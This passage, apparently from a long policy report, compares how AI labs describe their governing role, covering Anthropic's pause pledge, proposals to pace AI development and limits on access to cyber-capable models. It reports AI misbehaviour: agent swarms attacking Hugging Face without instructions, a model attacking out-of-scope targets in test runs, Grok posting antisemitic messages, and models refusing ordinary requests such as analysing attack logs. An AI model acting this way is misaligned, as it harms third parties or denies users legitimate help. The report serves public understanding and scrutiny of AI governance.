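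Anthropic no longer follows other labs, and in Part 2 Amodei acknowledges "a real tension" in leading. The leading company can pull others towards good practice more strongly, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". He says Anthropic has made many mistakes but has often given up revenue or much of its lead for its mission, and that its record justifies the strategy. In a June 2026 statement quoted by Dawn, Anthropic explained that it doesn't stop because a pause by one lab "would change who the front-runner is" without creating the wider deliberation that the world lacks. It said a meaningful pause would need several well-resourced labs, rules for starting and ending it, and somebody to oversee it.

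This answers critics who want Anthropic to shut down, but it is less convincing against those who only want it to stop leading. A company just behind the leader would still have powerful models to study, and its good practices would still attract recruits. Amodei concedes in a footnote that the Race to the Top still works, though less powerfully, for a company that isn't in front. Mowshowitz takes up this concession, arguing that Anthropic's progress induces other labs to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety, and that the safety gains don't justify this if the best safety practice is still "woefully inadequate".

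Nobody can observe how fast the field would have moved without Anthropic, so neither side can prove its case. But the downside of leading has probably grown. Anthropic told investors in its stock market filing that each new version of Claude "directly accelerates development of the next", as quoted in *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026), an AFP report in The Straits Times. If so, a lead now helps a lab extend it, and rivals have a stronger reason to catch up than they had in 2022.

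### "No one"

Even if all four premises are true, they show only that the world is better off with Anthropic than without it, not that Anthropic is entitled to set the rules for others.

Anderson Cooper interviewed Amodei on CBS's *60 Minutes* in November 2025. After Amodei said he was "deeply uncomfortable" with a few companies and a few people making these decisions, Cooper asked, "Who elected you and Sam Altman?" Amodei replied, "No one. Honestly, no one" (Fortune, 2025).

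Amodei was admitting that he has power without authority. He gave his discomfort as one reason he had "always advocated for responsible and thoughtful regulation". That is true only of fairly light regulation. Until 2026 Anthropic mainly supported laws that make companies disclose their safety procedures, and Amodei has acknowledged mixed feelings about SB 1047, a 2024 California bill aimed at preventing catastrophes. CBS pointed out that Congress had passed no law requiring commercial developers to test their models for safety, so the companies largely policed themselves. Despite his discomfort, Amodei went on making decisions that he thought others should have a part in.

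### What Anthropic asks of governments

Amodei's demands grew quickly over the following year. In January 2026 he published the essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, recommended it more for its remedies than for its warnings. Amodei imagined a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", meaning millions of AI systems that are each more capable than a Nobel laureate, and thought it "deeply unclear" whether political institutions were mature enough for such power. His first remedy was nevertheless modest, as he thought "the right place to start is with transparency legislation" (quoted in SiliconANGLE, 2026). Quartz noted that the essay also served to position Anthropic, since Amodei was competing for the same trillions of dollars that he described as a trap.

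By June Amodei no longer thought transparency was enough. He explains in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the dangers would take, so strict laws might have imposed pointless duties and missed the real risks. Disclosure was meant to come first and produce the evidence for better laws. He believes much of that evidence came from Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that could find serious weaknesses in other people's software. He now compares frontier models to aircraft. He wants a law that would have outside testers examine them and let the government block or reverse a release that is too dangerous, which would make Anthropic part of a regulated industry.

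Amodei worries that AI will soon be so capable that people cannot safely entrust it fully "to either governments or companies". He cites the East India Company as a warning that a business can become like a state, and argues that AI companies need more internal separation of powers than other firms, with Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust as an example. To protect people from overbearing governments, he proposes that anyone facing official action, such as a prosecution, have access to AI at least as capable as the state's. But that AI would presumably come from a lab too, so this check on government would depend on a company continuing to supply it.

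He also describes public worry about AI as "democratic accountability working as it should". To his credit, he rejects the view, popular in the industry, that AI merely needs better marketing. But people alarmed by Anthropic's warnings still need a legislature, regulator or court to act on their concerns.

On its *Policy* page, Anthropic similarly writes that AI "should not be governed by the industry alone" and that companies "shouldn't be the only ones" to decide whether their systems are safe. Both phrases leave the industry some role in governing AI, but the page doesn't specify how large. Anthropic prefers that democratically elected governments shape the rules, because they answer to their people. It also sells or supplies Claude to all three branches of the American government and is spending $350 million on policy trials, partnerships and research into AI's effects on work. Anthropic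 therefore advises governments that it also supplies and wants to be regulated by. That doesn't make its advice wrong, but governments should also get advice from other sources.

In September Amodei asked the industry to slow down. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes Anthropic's path as "a middle way" between abandoning AI to authoritarian powers and building it recklessly. Amodei had become convinced that careful building was no longer enough, because AI was increasingly helping to build its successors and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face without instructions to do so. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet. He thought a 2023 call for a pause had made little sense because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them, but that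 by 2026 researchers could learn a great deal from an extra year or two.

An Anthropic co-founder proposed three steps to pace AI development. First, each lab would admit independent evaluators, which Anthropic promised to do immediately. Second, labs in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law required it. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he wanted companies to begin setting standards together voluntarily because legislation is slow.

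In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the dangers worse, but doesn't think the industry should police itself or that Amodei should have so much power. He points out that when Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed slowing the race, the company was winning it and preparing to sell shares on the promise of a $30 trillion market. A slowdown that preserved everyone's position would therefore suit Anthropic. According to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, sceptics had also seen the company's June warnings about self-improving AI as a business strategy, and one researcher, Mark Riedl, spoke of a "hype train".

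The motive is hard to establish and matters less than who holds power. Amodei wants governments involved, and his November essay, quoted by Mowshowitz, argues that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution. He also wants any federal law to be a minimum that states can exceed in most areas, whereas OpenAI's June agenda calls for a federal framework that overrides state laws on the same risks. On this point Anthropic accepts more outside control than OpenAI does. But in practice a voluntary agreement among labs would come first, and it might go against the wishes of an elected government. President Trump rejected the slowdown, as Alberto recounts, and the Chinese newspaper Global Times called it an attempt to preserve American dominance. Amodei's plan relies on democratic governments to give the pace of AI some legitimacy, but it is unclear what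 would happen under the plan if one of them refused.

### The pledge to pause

Anthropic weakened its own commitments while it was asking more of governments. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first issued in September 2023, is a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks. The original version defined levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each level required. It also required Anthropic, in a passage quoted by PC Gamer, to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its progress outstripped its ability to follow the safety procedures.

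On 24 February 2026 Anthropic (2026) announced a third version without that rule. The company confirmed to Business Insider, according to Firstpost, that it would "no longer abide by its commitment" to pause or delay new models when its safety measures had not kept up with them. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) instead contains recommendations for the whole industry, a roadmap for safety work, and risk reports with provisions for outside review. It also has an appendix on competitors, under which Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a rival. Anthropic revised the policy three more times by the end of May.

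The company gave several reasons. It had hoped the industry would come to agree about the risks, but that had not happened. It also argued that if one developer paused while less careful ones carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" (quoted in Shapero, 2026, *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*). According to Futurism, Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that stopping "wouldn't actually help anyone" and that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Semafor reports that a board member wrote of the danger of "tying [ourselves] to the mast". In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei writes that running the policy showed that a company with a fixed list of safeguards can spend nearly all its compliance work on things that turn out to matter little, while bigger risks go unlisted.

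Amodei's lesson is a good reason to keep revising the safeguards, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic had to give up the duty to pause when the revised ones weren't ready. The reason was competition, and it follows from the founding argument. If the world is safer with Anthropic at the frontier, then any restraint that would make Anthropic lose its place there looks harmful. This reasoning could excuse the company from almost any promise that would set it back, for as long as a less careful rival exists. But such rivals already existed in 2023, and a pause would put Anthropic at a disadvantage only if others kept going, so outsiders could reasonably have assumed that Anthropic had taken this into account when it made the pledge.

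In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz reports that many people who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments, and that some now consider every lab's safety promises worthless. He also asks why anyone else should make a commitment that Anthropic could not. This is the Race to the Top in reverse, because if competitors copy a company's good example, its retreat gives them an excuse to retreat too.

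Anthropic at least announced and defended the change in public, whereas OpenAI left its promise to assist a rival out of its new principles without comment. Anthropic can also still hold back, as it did when it delayed the training run mentioned in its prospectus. In Part 2, Amodei promises that Anthropic would stop altogether if it no longer believed AI could be built safely. But that promise depends on what Anthropic's leaders believe, while the old policy tied a pause to published capability levels that outsiders could check. The September commitment to admit evaluators shows that the company still makes unilateral promises when it can keep them without losing the lead.

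### Tasks and government

On 25 November 2026, Axios published *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026). It cited unnamed sources who said a common view inside Anthropic was that humanity should hand some decisions to superintelligent AI. People familiar with internal discussions described a consensus "among some employees" that people will, and in many cases should, safely give such systems authority. Those who hold this view reportedly argue that once AI can demonstrably prevent disasters better than any person, refusing it control becomes irrational or even unethical. They compare this to self-driving cars, saying people should drive much less once the cars are clearly safer.

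Mills also cited a slide from several years ago, released in litigation, that described Anthropic's vision of a better world as a "utopia ruled by god in a box". She didn't say how many employees shared the view, and a slide that old is weak evidence of what the company wants now. Dean Ball of OpenAI told her that the idea was extremely common among people who work on AI safety, though not all of them welcome it. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that Amodei had often argued for human control and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

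Amodei answered the same day in a long post on X, which NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'* reproduces. He called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. He wrote that defenders of autocracy have claimed since ancient times that it makes better and faster decisions than democracy. Even if they were right, he argued, people should not give up legitimacy or self-determination for efficiency or security, and the same holds for government by AI. He noted that *The Adolescence of Technology* also warns against AI labs usurping power, which in his view includes taking power and handing it to an AI. He was in effect saying that good results cannot replace participation, a stronger claim than Anthropic's founding argument requires.

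He then distinguished running the world from doing tasks such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing a whole program. His view of automating such tasks is "mixed". It can save many lives, but it could also destroy jobs too quickly, and researchers may not be able to trust an AI's work on making AI safe. People might also want to keep doing some things themselves even when machines do them better. He accused some rival executives of repeating slogans about "human control and agency" while selling much the same products. *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, agreed with his criticism of the slogans. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) notes that Axios stood by its reporting.

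In The Straits Times, AFP reported the denial alongside two of Amodei's earlier remarks, one from 2024 about AI leaders and one from February 2026 about life-critical cases. AFP noted that he had not addressed them. Mills had cited both remarks, along with two others.

| When | What Amodei said | What he was talking about |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2024 | AI systems might distribute resources according to what they think "makes sense to reward in humans" | One possible future economy, in *Machines of Loving Grace*; he added that the criteria could derive from human values |
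| November 2024 | AI systems "will be the leaders" and will be "ordering humans" around | Scientific research, in which a professor now supervises students |
| February 2026 | In "life-critical, safety-critical cases, we really want to turn it over" to AI | Decisions in which a mistake can kill |
| February 2026 | Fully autonomous weapons may one day be needed to defend democracy | War against an adversary that uses such weapons first |

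The remark about research was a prediction about laboratories, though AFP's shortened quotation makes it sound more like a forecast about society. Mills also reports his view that people will often want "to stay in charge", even where machines would decide better. He did address the remark about weapons, calling it absurd to hold that against him when he had put Anthropic's future at risk by refusing to let the American military use the company's current models in autonomous weapons. So the record contains no call for AI to rule. His denial is credible as a statement of his own position, but it doesn't refute what Mills reported about his employees.

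The distinction is less secure than the denial. If a hospital lets an AI read its X-rays, the AI is doing a task, and patients benefit if it misses fewer tumours. The hospital might then let it decide which of ten patients gets the only free bed in intensive care. Lives are at stake here too, and the AI might save more of them than a tired doctor would. But the decision requires a view on whether the young should come before the old, or the sickest before those most likely to recover. If every hospital in a country used the same model, its answer would in effect be national policy, although no parliament had adopted it. The economy in *Machines of Loving Grace* raises the same problem on a larger scale, because deciding who gets what is a large part of what governments do.

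People could therefore hand over much of government one sensible task at a time. Ball has a similar worry, that people might lose control without anyone seizing it. So does the historian Yuval Noah Harari, whom Castro quotes, and who fears that people will soon no longer understand finance or politics. Amodei would probably reply that no single decision-maker should settle how far automation goes. His post leaves some of these choices to society and government, some to AI companies and some to individual consumers. He doesn't say who should make which choices, though the hospital's patients would need to know that.

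He leaves the same gap when he discusses AI that builds AI. He wrote that "we may want limits" on it, and that Anthropic doesn't think Claude could safely build one frontier model after another without anyone properly supervising or understanding the work. AFP noted that he didn't say where to set the limits, and that, according to the company's filing, Claude wrote over 90% of the contributions to its codebase in September. The two statements are compatible, because writing code under human direction is very different from designing a successor alone. Amodei's November essay proposes that legislation impose speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, but until such a law passes, Anthropic decides how much of the next Claude the current one may build.

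## How do Google, Meta, Microsoft, xAI and labs outside the United States describe their role?

OpenAI and Anthropic have presented themselves as stewards of a dangerous technology. Mark Zuckerberg thinks the main danger would come from leaving the technology with a few stewards, and Meta has based its public position on that view. The other labs have written less about their role in society, and some have reversed what they wrote earlier.

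### Meta

Meta's newest statement comes from Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta Superintelligence Labs and sounds more anxious than the company's founder. He published an essay on X on 22 November 2026, and The Free Press Journal's *'Humanity Should Not Surrender Control To AI'* sets out its argument. Wang thinks the scientific problems of making AI more capable are probably solved, leaving only know-how in particular fields, "plumbing" and experimentation. His clearest evidence was a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old problem about prime numbers, which a mathematician at Anthropic had found with Claude and announced two days earlier. Wang argues that AI research is far less demanding than that proof, so models will soon automate it and improve themselves. He finds it hard to imagine people controlling unconstrained self-improvement, or a system 1,000 times more capable than they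 are.

Independent mathematicians reportedly consider the proof almost certainly valid, but it is less certain that success in mathematics will extend to research, because a computer can check a proof line by line, while nobody can check in advance whether an experiment justifies a month of computing time. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, replied that current systems still fail at routine tasks that children can do, according to EconoTimes' *AI Leaders Debate Whether Humans Can Keep Control of Society's Future* (2026).

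Wang called it lazy to assume that superintelligence is inevitable and that the only task is to make it safe. "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI", he wrote, as quoted in TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence*. He wanted the whole industry to leave its "default path". Will Fithian, a Berkeley statistician quoted by Common Dreams, broadly agreed but pointed out that Wang never says Meta will slow down or that a government should make it do so.

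The next day Wang defended Meta's record in a post that ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026) reproduces. He cited a delay of several months to Meta's Muse model and the voluntary accord on AI safety that Meta and its competitors signed at the White House in September. He also cited Zuckerberg's call for all labs to use the vast majority of their computing power to serve customers rather than for self-improvement. That is the closest Meta comes to a limit on self-improvement, and an auditor could in principle check it. But it limits only the share of computing power used, and Meta's total is large. CBS News' *5 takeaways from Zuckerberg's essay on his vision for superintelligence* puts Meta's capital budget for 2026 at $145 billion, largely for data centres, so even a tenth of its computing power could support a very large self-improvement programme.

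Zuckerberg had rejected a coordinated slowdown on 15 September, three days after Amodei proposed one. He wrote that every lab has the "responsibility and incentive" to move at a safe pace and can do so on its own, and he gave Meta's delay of Muse as an example, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). He argued that a company whose model hurts people faces legal and financial consequences, and that users will abandon agents that don't do what the users intended. He also recommended that labs let a wide range of outside experts and critics review their work, as he said Meta does.

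These incentives are real when the person harmed is the customer. If Meta's agent books the wrong flight, the traveller can switch to another company's. But when the agent successfully helps a user defraud a stranger, the user has no reason to complain, and the stranger has to discover what happened and then sue. For the disasters that worry Wang, the damages could exceed what any company could pay, so the threat of a lawsuit would deter much less than the size of the harm suggests.

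Zuckerberg gives the fullest account of Meta's role in *The Future is for Everyone*, an essay of 10 August. He argues that people's values conflict, so no single superintelligence could be benevolent to everybody, and that safety must come from a balance of power. For example, if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person could win in court while in the wrong, but he expects that justice would be fairer than it is now if everyone had one. He applies the same reasoning to cybersecurity, where widely available AI would help system owners find and repair weaknesses.

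The lawyer example depends on both sides having equally good lawyers. Zuckerberg promises free versions for billions of people and an auction for extra computing power. A landlord could then buy far more computing power for his AI lawyer than his tenant could afford. Elsewhere, Zuckerberg accepts that more computing power gives one side an advantage, since he expects the police and the military to stay ahead of criminals by having more of it.

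Zuckerberg's argument is weakest on biological weapons, because one person can release a pathogen much faster than millions of well-equipped people can develop and distribute a vaccine. He treats this risk separately. He would restrict dangerous materials more than knowledge, speed up the approval of treatments, and adjust the strategy "if we begin to see harmful examples emerge". People have been able to make harmful compounds for decades and have rarely done so, which is some evidence for his relaxed approach. But if the first harmful example is a contagious disease, it could already be a catastrophe.

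Zuckerberg also wants each agent to share its user's values, not the company's. He complains that one leading model refused to help draft a letter to a school's prospective parents on the grounds that standardised testing was unethical. On this view, the nurse who asks about a fatal dose should normally get an answer. He allows restrictions where they are "truly required", though somebody at Meta would presumably still judge when that is. Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) reports that Meta's independent board will approve the safety criteria for releases and review whether models meet them.

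Zuckerberg would give the government early access to new models but little power over their release. Labs would give officials checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved partway through training, and provide engineers to help them repair vulnerable systems before the public gets the finished version. He warns that any policy that delays American releases "even by a month" could make the country lose its lead, though he grants that more time may be worthwhile when that lead is longer.

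Meta's commitment to openness has varied much more than its language about empowerment. In 2024 Zuckerberg called open-source AI the path forward, and Meta let developers download its Llama models. A year later, in a letter that SVDaily's *Zuckerberg Promotes Superintelligence at Meta* (2025) reprints, he promised "personal superintelligence" for everyone but said Meta must be "careful about what we choose to open source". Fortune (2025) read this as preparation for a retreat from openness, and Meta then turned to proprietary models that it could charge for, according to Griffin and Wagner's *5 key takeaways from Mark Zuckerberg's 6,500-word manifesto on AI*. Meta partly reversed the retreat when it published the August essay, releasing the weights of Muse Glimmer and promising those of a version of the larger Muse Spark 1.2. Muse Glimmer is small enough to run on a home computer with one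 graphics chip, according to Sunnetci's *Meta launches new AI model as Zuckerberg warns against concentration of power* (2026).

### Microsoft

Whereas Zuckerberg wants AI to take on its user's values, Microsoft wants to set its AI's most important values itself. Microsoft AI's draft *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* set out in September 2026 what the company wants from its own models. In November Microsoft (2026) announced that it was working with more than 40 organisations, including Mastercard and Volvo Cars, on open standards that would help its customers control AI agents. The standards would let a business reconstruct what an agent did and verify it independently.

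The draft's premise is that people matter more than AI, and it would make Microsoft's models subordinate to people. The models must not resist correction or shutdown, expand their own goals or hide their reasoning from reviewers. If a model can complete a task only by breaking a rule, it should fail the task. Digital Trends' *Microsoft’s new AI rulebook puts human control above everything else* reports that Microsoft's "Absolute Constraints" take priority over the policies of the business that has built a service on the model, which in turn take priority over the user's wishes.

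Origo's *A Microsoft meghúzta a vörös vonalat* (2026) points out that neither that business nor its users can switch the constraints off. Most of the constraints cover things that few people would defend, such as help with chemical weapons or images of child abuse. But Origo also reports that Microsoft's models would refuse erotic and romantic role-play. Adults disagree about whether that is harmful, so Microsoft would be deciding a question of taste and morals for all its users. "Human control" in the code therefore gives Microsoft the most control and users the least.

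In its draft code of conduct, Microsoft declares that its models are not conscious and rejects the idea that they might deserve welfare or rights, according to The Indian Express' *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control*. Anthropic, by contrast, treats Claude's moral status as deeply uncertain in its constitution. Yet Microsoft concedes that the science is "far from settled", in a passage quoted by ITPro's *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development*. Its stated reason for its position is that training a system to imitate consciousness makes the system harder to control. That is a good argument against the imitation, but it doesn't establish that the models have no experiences.

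Microsoft asked the public to comment on the draft after consulting specialists and business leaders and holding focus groups. Neither OpenAI's April principles nor Zuckerberg's essay invited public comment. Microsoft's questions included what "human flourishing" should mean in practice, where the wording was too loose to evaluate, and how a model should treat a user in a sensitive state. The September reports said the consultation would last six weeks, but EconoTimes later said nine, so Microsoft may have extended it. The company promised to publish what it learned and a revised code by the end of the year, and to use that code in training from 2027.

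The consultation gave outsiders a chance to change the rules before Microsoft trained any model on them, which adds a little input legitimacy. How much depends on what Microsoft does with the answers, because it chose the questions and will write the final text. Comparing the draft with the final text will show whether Microsoft changed anything it would have preferred to keep. A ban on romantic role-play would be a good test, since many users may have objected to it and Microsoft could drop it without making anyone less safe.

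Microsoft's contract with OpenAI barred it from pursuing AGI until October 2025, as NDTV Profit's *Microsoft Executive Vows To Halt AI Work If It Imperils Humanity* explains. A month later, its AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, announced a programme of "humanist superintelligence", and in December he promised not to continue developing any system that might "run away from us". He thought this position was unusual in the industry, but OpenAI and Anthropic have since made similar promises. Each of the three companies would decide for itself when to stop. By September 2026, after OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, Suleyman no longer thought that individual restraint was enough. He called the attack a "warning shot" and said it was time for labs to coordinate. The day before, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had backed Amodei's call for a slower pace. EconoTimes reports that in November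 Suleyman said enforceable rules mattered more than trying to predict when superintelligence would arrive.

### Google

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said at Davos in January 2026 that he would support a pause if every other company and country joined it. He has also proposed three international bodies: a research centre like CERN, the European physics laboratory, where scientists would work together on the last steps towards AGI; an inspector like the International Atomic Energy Agency to watch for unsafe projects; and something like a technical United Nations to decide how people use the results. Under this plan, Google would hand the most important decisions to institutions it didn't control. None of these bodies exists, and Hassabis has not said that Google would stop competing until they do.

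Google has loosened its rules on AI. In 2018, after thousands of employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage, Google published AI Principles that named four kinds of application it would not pursue, including weapons and surveillance that violates international norms. In February 2025 it replaced them with principles that contain no such list. Google now says it will build AI where the likely benefits substantially outweigh the foreseeable risks, under human oversight and in line with widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. Hassabis and his colleague James Manyika argued that democracies should lead in AI, and that companies and governments with shared values should work together on it, including for national security.

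In 2019, a Google engineer who objected to a weapons contract could point to a sentence in the company's AI principles that forbade it. Since 2025, she has had to persuade her managers that the contract's risks outweigh its benefits. Google can reasonably defend the change by arguing that voters and their governments should decide how a democracy defends itself, and that a supplier overrides them if it refuses to help. The change also opened a large market to Google. It is in tension with Hassabis's international plans, which would need China's cooperation, because China is one of the countries that he and Manyika did not want to lead in AI.

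### xAI

Elon Musk was warning about AI before most of his competitors were selling it, and he has continued to do so. He endorsed Wang's essay in November 2026, according to EconoTimes. In 2024 he supported SB 1047, the California bill Amodei had mixed feelings about, arguing that the state should regulate AI as it regulates any product that could endanger the public. In March 2023 he signed an open letter asking labs to pause training of the most powerful models for six months, and governments to step in if the labs refused.

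By July 2023 Musk had launched xAI, whose stated purpose is to understand the true nature of the universe. He argued that a "maximally curious" AI would be safe because it would find a world with people in it more interesting than one without them. That would give people little protection, since scientists also experiment on animals that interest them. His move from asking for a pause to building AI himself resembles Anthropic's founding argument, though he has said much less than Anthropic about what would make his lab more careful than its competitors.

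Musk says that xAI's chatbot, Grok, should seek the truth. He and his staff have intervened when they disliked its answers, even though truth-seeking appears to leave nobody in charge of Grok's values. In July 2025 xAI instructed Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. Grok then posted antisemitic messages, some praising Hitler, and the company removed the instruction and apologised.

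### Mistral and DeepSeek

Mistral, founded in Paris in 2023, presents itself as an alternative to a small group of American suppliers. It publishes the weights of many of its models so that businesses and ministries can adapt them and run them on their own computers. Its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, told the New York Times in 2024 that he didn't believe in AGI and compared talk of it to talk of creating God. He therefore sees little need for a lab to act as humanity's guardian. Mistral has argued that governments should regulate the applications of AI more than the underlying models, and in 2025 Mensch joined other European executives in asking the EU to delay parts of its AI Act.

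DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, rarely speaks in public. In a 2024 interview with the Chinese outlet 36Kr, he said that China could not remain a follower in AI forever. He also said that DeepSeek would keep its models open because openness attracts talent and respect. Like Mistral, he wanted to end dependence on others, but he said almost nothing about who should control the technology once his company had caught up.

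Mistral and DeepSeek have very different relationships with their governments. The French state invests in Mistral through its public investment bank, is a customer, and supports the company when it lobbies in Brussels. The state can put pressure on Mistral by withdrawing that support, but Mistral is free to criticise the law and campaign to change it. DeepSeek operates under Chinese rules, in force since August 2023, that require public AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and to pass a security assessment if they could sway public opinion. In keeping with these rules, its chatbot avoids questions about the Tiananmen Square killings of 1989. But because the model's weights are public, developers abroad have been able to retrain it to answer them, so a foreign company can have more control over the model than a Chinese citizen who uses the official app.

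### The positions compared

The table records what the labs or their leaders have said they want, which may differ from what they do. An empty cell means no clear public statement is known.

| Lab | Who should set the pace? | Who should have access? | Who should decide the model's values? | May a government overrule the lab? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | Developers together, with society settling the ultimate limit | Everyone | Democratic processes, not labs alone | In 2023, yes, through an international authority; in 2026 it asked for compulsory testing |
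| Anthropic | Labs by agreement at first, then the law | The public, once a model has passed safety tests | Anthropic, in its constitution for Claude | Yes, by blocking or reversing a dangerous release |
| Google | International bodies; a pause only if everyone joins | | Google, within international law and human rights | |
| Meta | Each lab for itself | Everyone, partly through open weights | Each user | It should see models early, but seldom delay them |
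| Microsoft | Labs in coordination | | Microsoft first, then business customers, then users | Rules should be enforceable; by whom is unclear |
| xAI | Labs, or governments if labs won't pause (2023) | | | Yes, as with other risky products (2024) |
| Mistral | | Everyone, through open weights | Developers who adapt the model | Over applications more than over models |
| DeepSeek | | Everyone, through open weights | | |

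DeepSeek's last two cells are empty because the company hasn't stated its position, but Chinese law already determines much of the answer for its services in China.

None of these labs claims a right to govern. They give up little by agreeing on this, because a company can disclaim the right and still make the decisions. Meta comes closest to giving up some of those decisions when it releases a model's weights, since it cannot change or withdraw copies that people have already downloaded. But it has kept more of that control since it turned to proprietary models.

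The labs disagree most openly about releasing open weights. Supporters of open weights point to the attack on Hugging Face. The Indian Express' *Personal AI for everyone, billions for data centres* recounts that when the company tried to analyse the attackers' logs, closed models such as Claude treated the material as potentially malicious, so it used GLM 5.2, a Chinese model that it could run on its own machines. This is a good example of a closed lab's caution obstructing a defender, but it doesn't answer the objection that an attacker can download the same model. Amodei wrote in July 2026 that he wanted safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, "open and closed". Such tests are compatible with open release but would probably prevent it for the strongest models.

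In the debate over slowing down, Meta is the only one of the five largest American labs to argue that each company can be left to set its own pace. Griffin and Wagner describe Zuckerberg's case for broad access as a "quiet jab" at OpenAI and Anthropic, which lead the race. Meta would gain from a rule that let it catch up, and Anthropic would gain from one that preserved its lead, so we can't tell from their interests which of them is right.

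The labs revealed their attitudes to binding law in July 2025, when the EU asked them to sign a voluntary code of practice that helps companies comply with its AI Act. Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral signed. xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused, saying the code went beyond the Act and created legal uncertainty. The Act itself binds all of them when they offer their models in Europe, whether or not they signed.

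## Which public functions do labs already perform?

Several labs already do work that people usually expect of a public body, though no lab claims a right to govern. For example, they decide who may have a dangerous tool, and they help to decide when the public learns of a security flaw in the software behind government websites. No legislature gave them these jobs. They mostly took them on because they had built something that required a decision no public body was ready to make.

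### Who may use the most dangerous models

In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to release Claude Mythos Preview to the public, because the general-purpose model had turned out to be very good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. Instead, as Mowshowitz recounts in *OpenAI #16*, Anthropic supplied the model to leading cybersecurity companies so that they could fix thousands of "zero-day" flaws, which are flaws that a program's makers don't yet know about. Anthropic called the scheme Project Glasswing and chose its members, roughly by how useful they would be to defence. Companies that could fix widely used software got the model before people who might use it to attack.

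Companies that Anthropic left out had nowhere to appeal. Mowshowitz's *AI #166* reports that Anthropic wanted to expand access from about 50 companies to about 120, and that White House officials in effect vetoed the plan. One of their concerns was that the government itself might not get enough use of the model. An elected government therefore overruled a lab's decision about access, but it did so informally and partly as a customer. Neither Anthropic nor the government gave a hearing to the roughly 70 companies that would have gained access.

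OpenAI began preparing to ration cyber abilities in December 2025, before it released GPT-6 Astra. That month it announced both tiered access for customers who defend computer systems and an advisory group of experienced defenders, the Frontier Risk Council, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Warns New Models Pose ‘High’ Cybersecurity Risk* (2025). By June 2026 it was running a programme called Daybreak, in which selected researchers used a specialised model to hunt for flaws, according to Techzine's *OpenAI tackles open source vulnerabilities with Patch the Planet*.

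OpenAI's criteria come from its own Preparedness Framework. In the 2025 version, a model is "High" in cybersecurity if it removes bottlenecks that now limit attacks. It is "Critical" if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI must then have safeguards in place even during development. A group of staff advises on how to classify a model and whether its safeguards are good enough. The company's leaders decide, and a committee of the board can reverse their decisions.

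On 7 August 2026, less than a month after its agents had attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI warned that it could not rule out that its Astra model had reached the Critical level. It stopped internal work on Astra unless the work met stricter controls, Reuters reported. On 1 September it classed Astra as Critical, a first for one of its models, and said that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber abilities, according to Axios. Two days later it began to supply Astra to a limited set of organisations and promised it to paying ChatGPT users and software developers over the following days.

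The version for ordinary customers refuses advanced hacking requests. OpenAI planned to admit more security workers through Daybreak and loosen the safeguards for them, which would create a tier between the public and the testers.

Suppose a hospital engineer wants Astra to try attacking the hospital's records system to find out whether a flaw would let an intruder in. She needs a place in one of the upper tiers, and OpenAI decides whether she gets it. If the police in England refuse someone a firearm certificate, that person can appeal to the Crown Court. The engineer can try a rival's model or ask OpenAI to reconsider, but no law gives her the right to appeal to anyone else.

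The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, examined Astra before its release. It ran the model in a simulated network with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off. Astra completed an unprompted attack on targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The Next Web reported these results on 28 September, more than three weeks after Astra began reaching customers. AISI could advise OpenAI but had no power to stop the release.

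The results support OpenAI's decision to withhold the abilities from most people. They also expose a weakness in restricting access by user, which is designed to keep a tool away from people with bad intentions. A model that attacks the wrong target without being told to is dangerous even when an honest engineer uses it, and OpenAI planned to loosen the filters for security workers.

### Rules for a billion users

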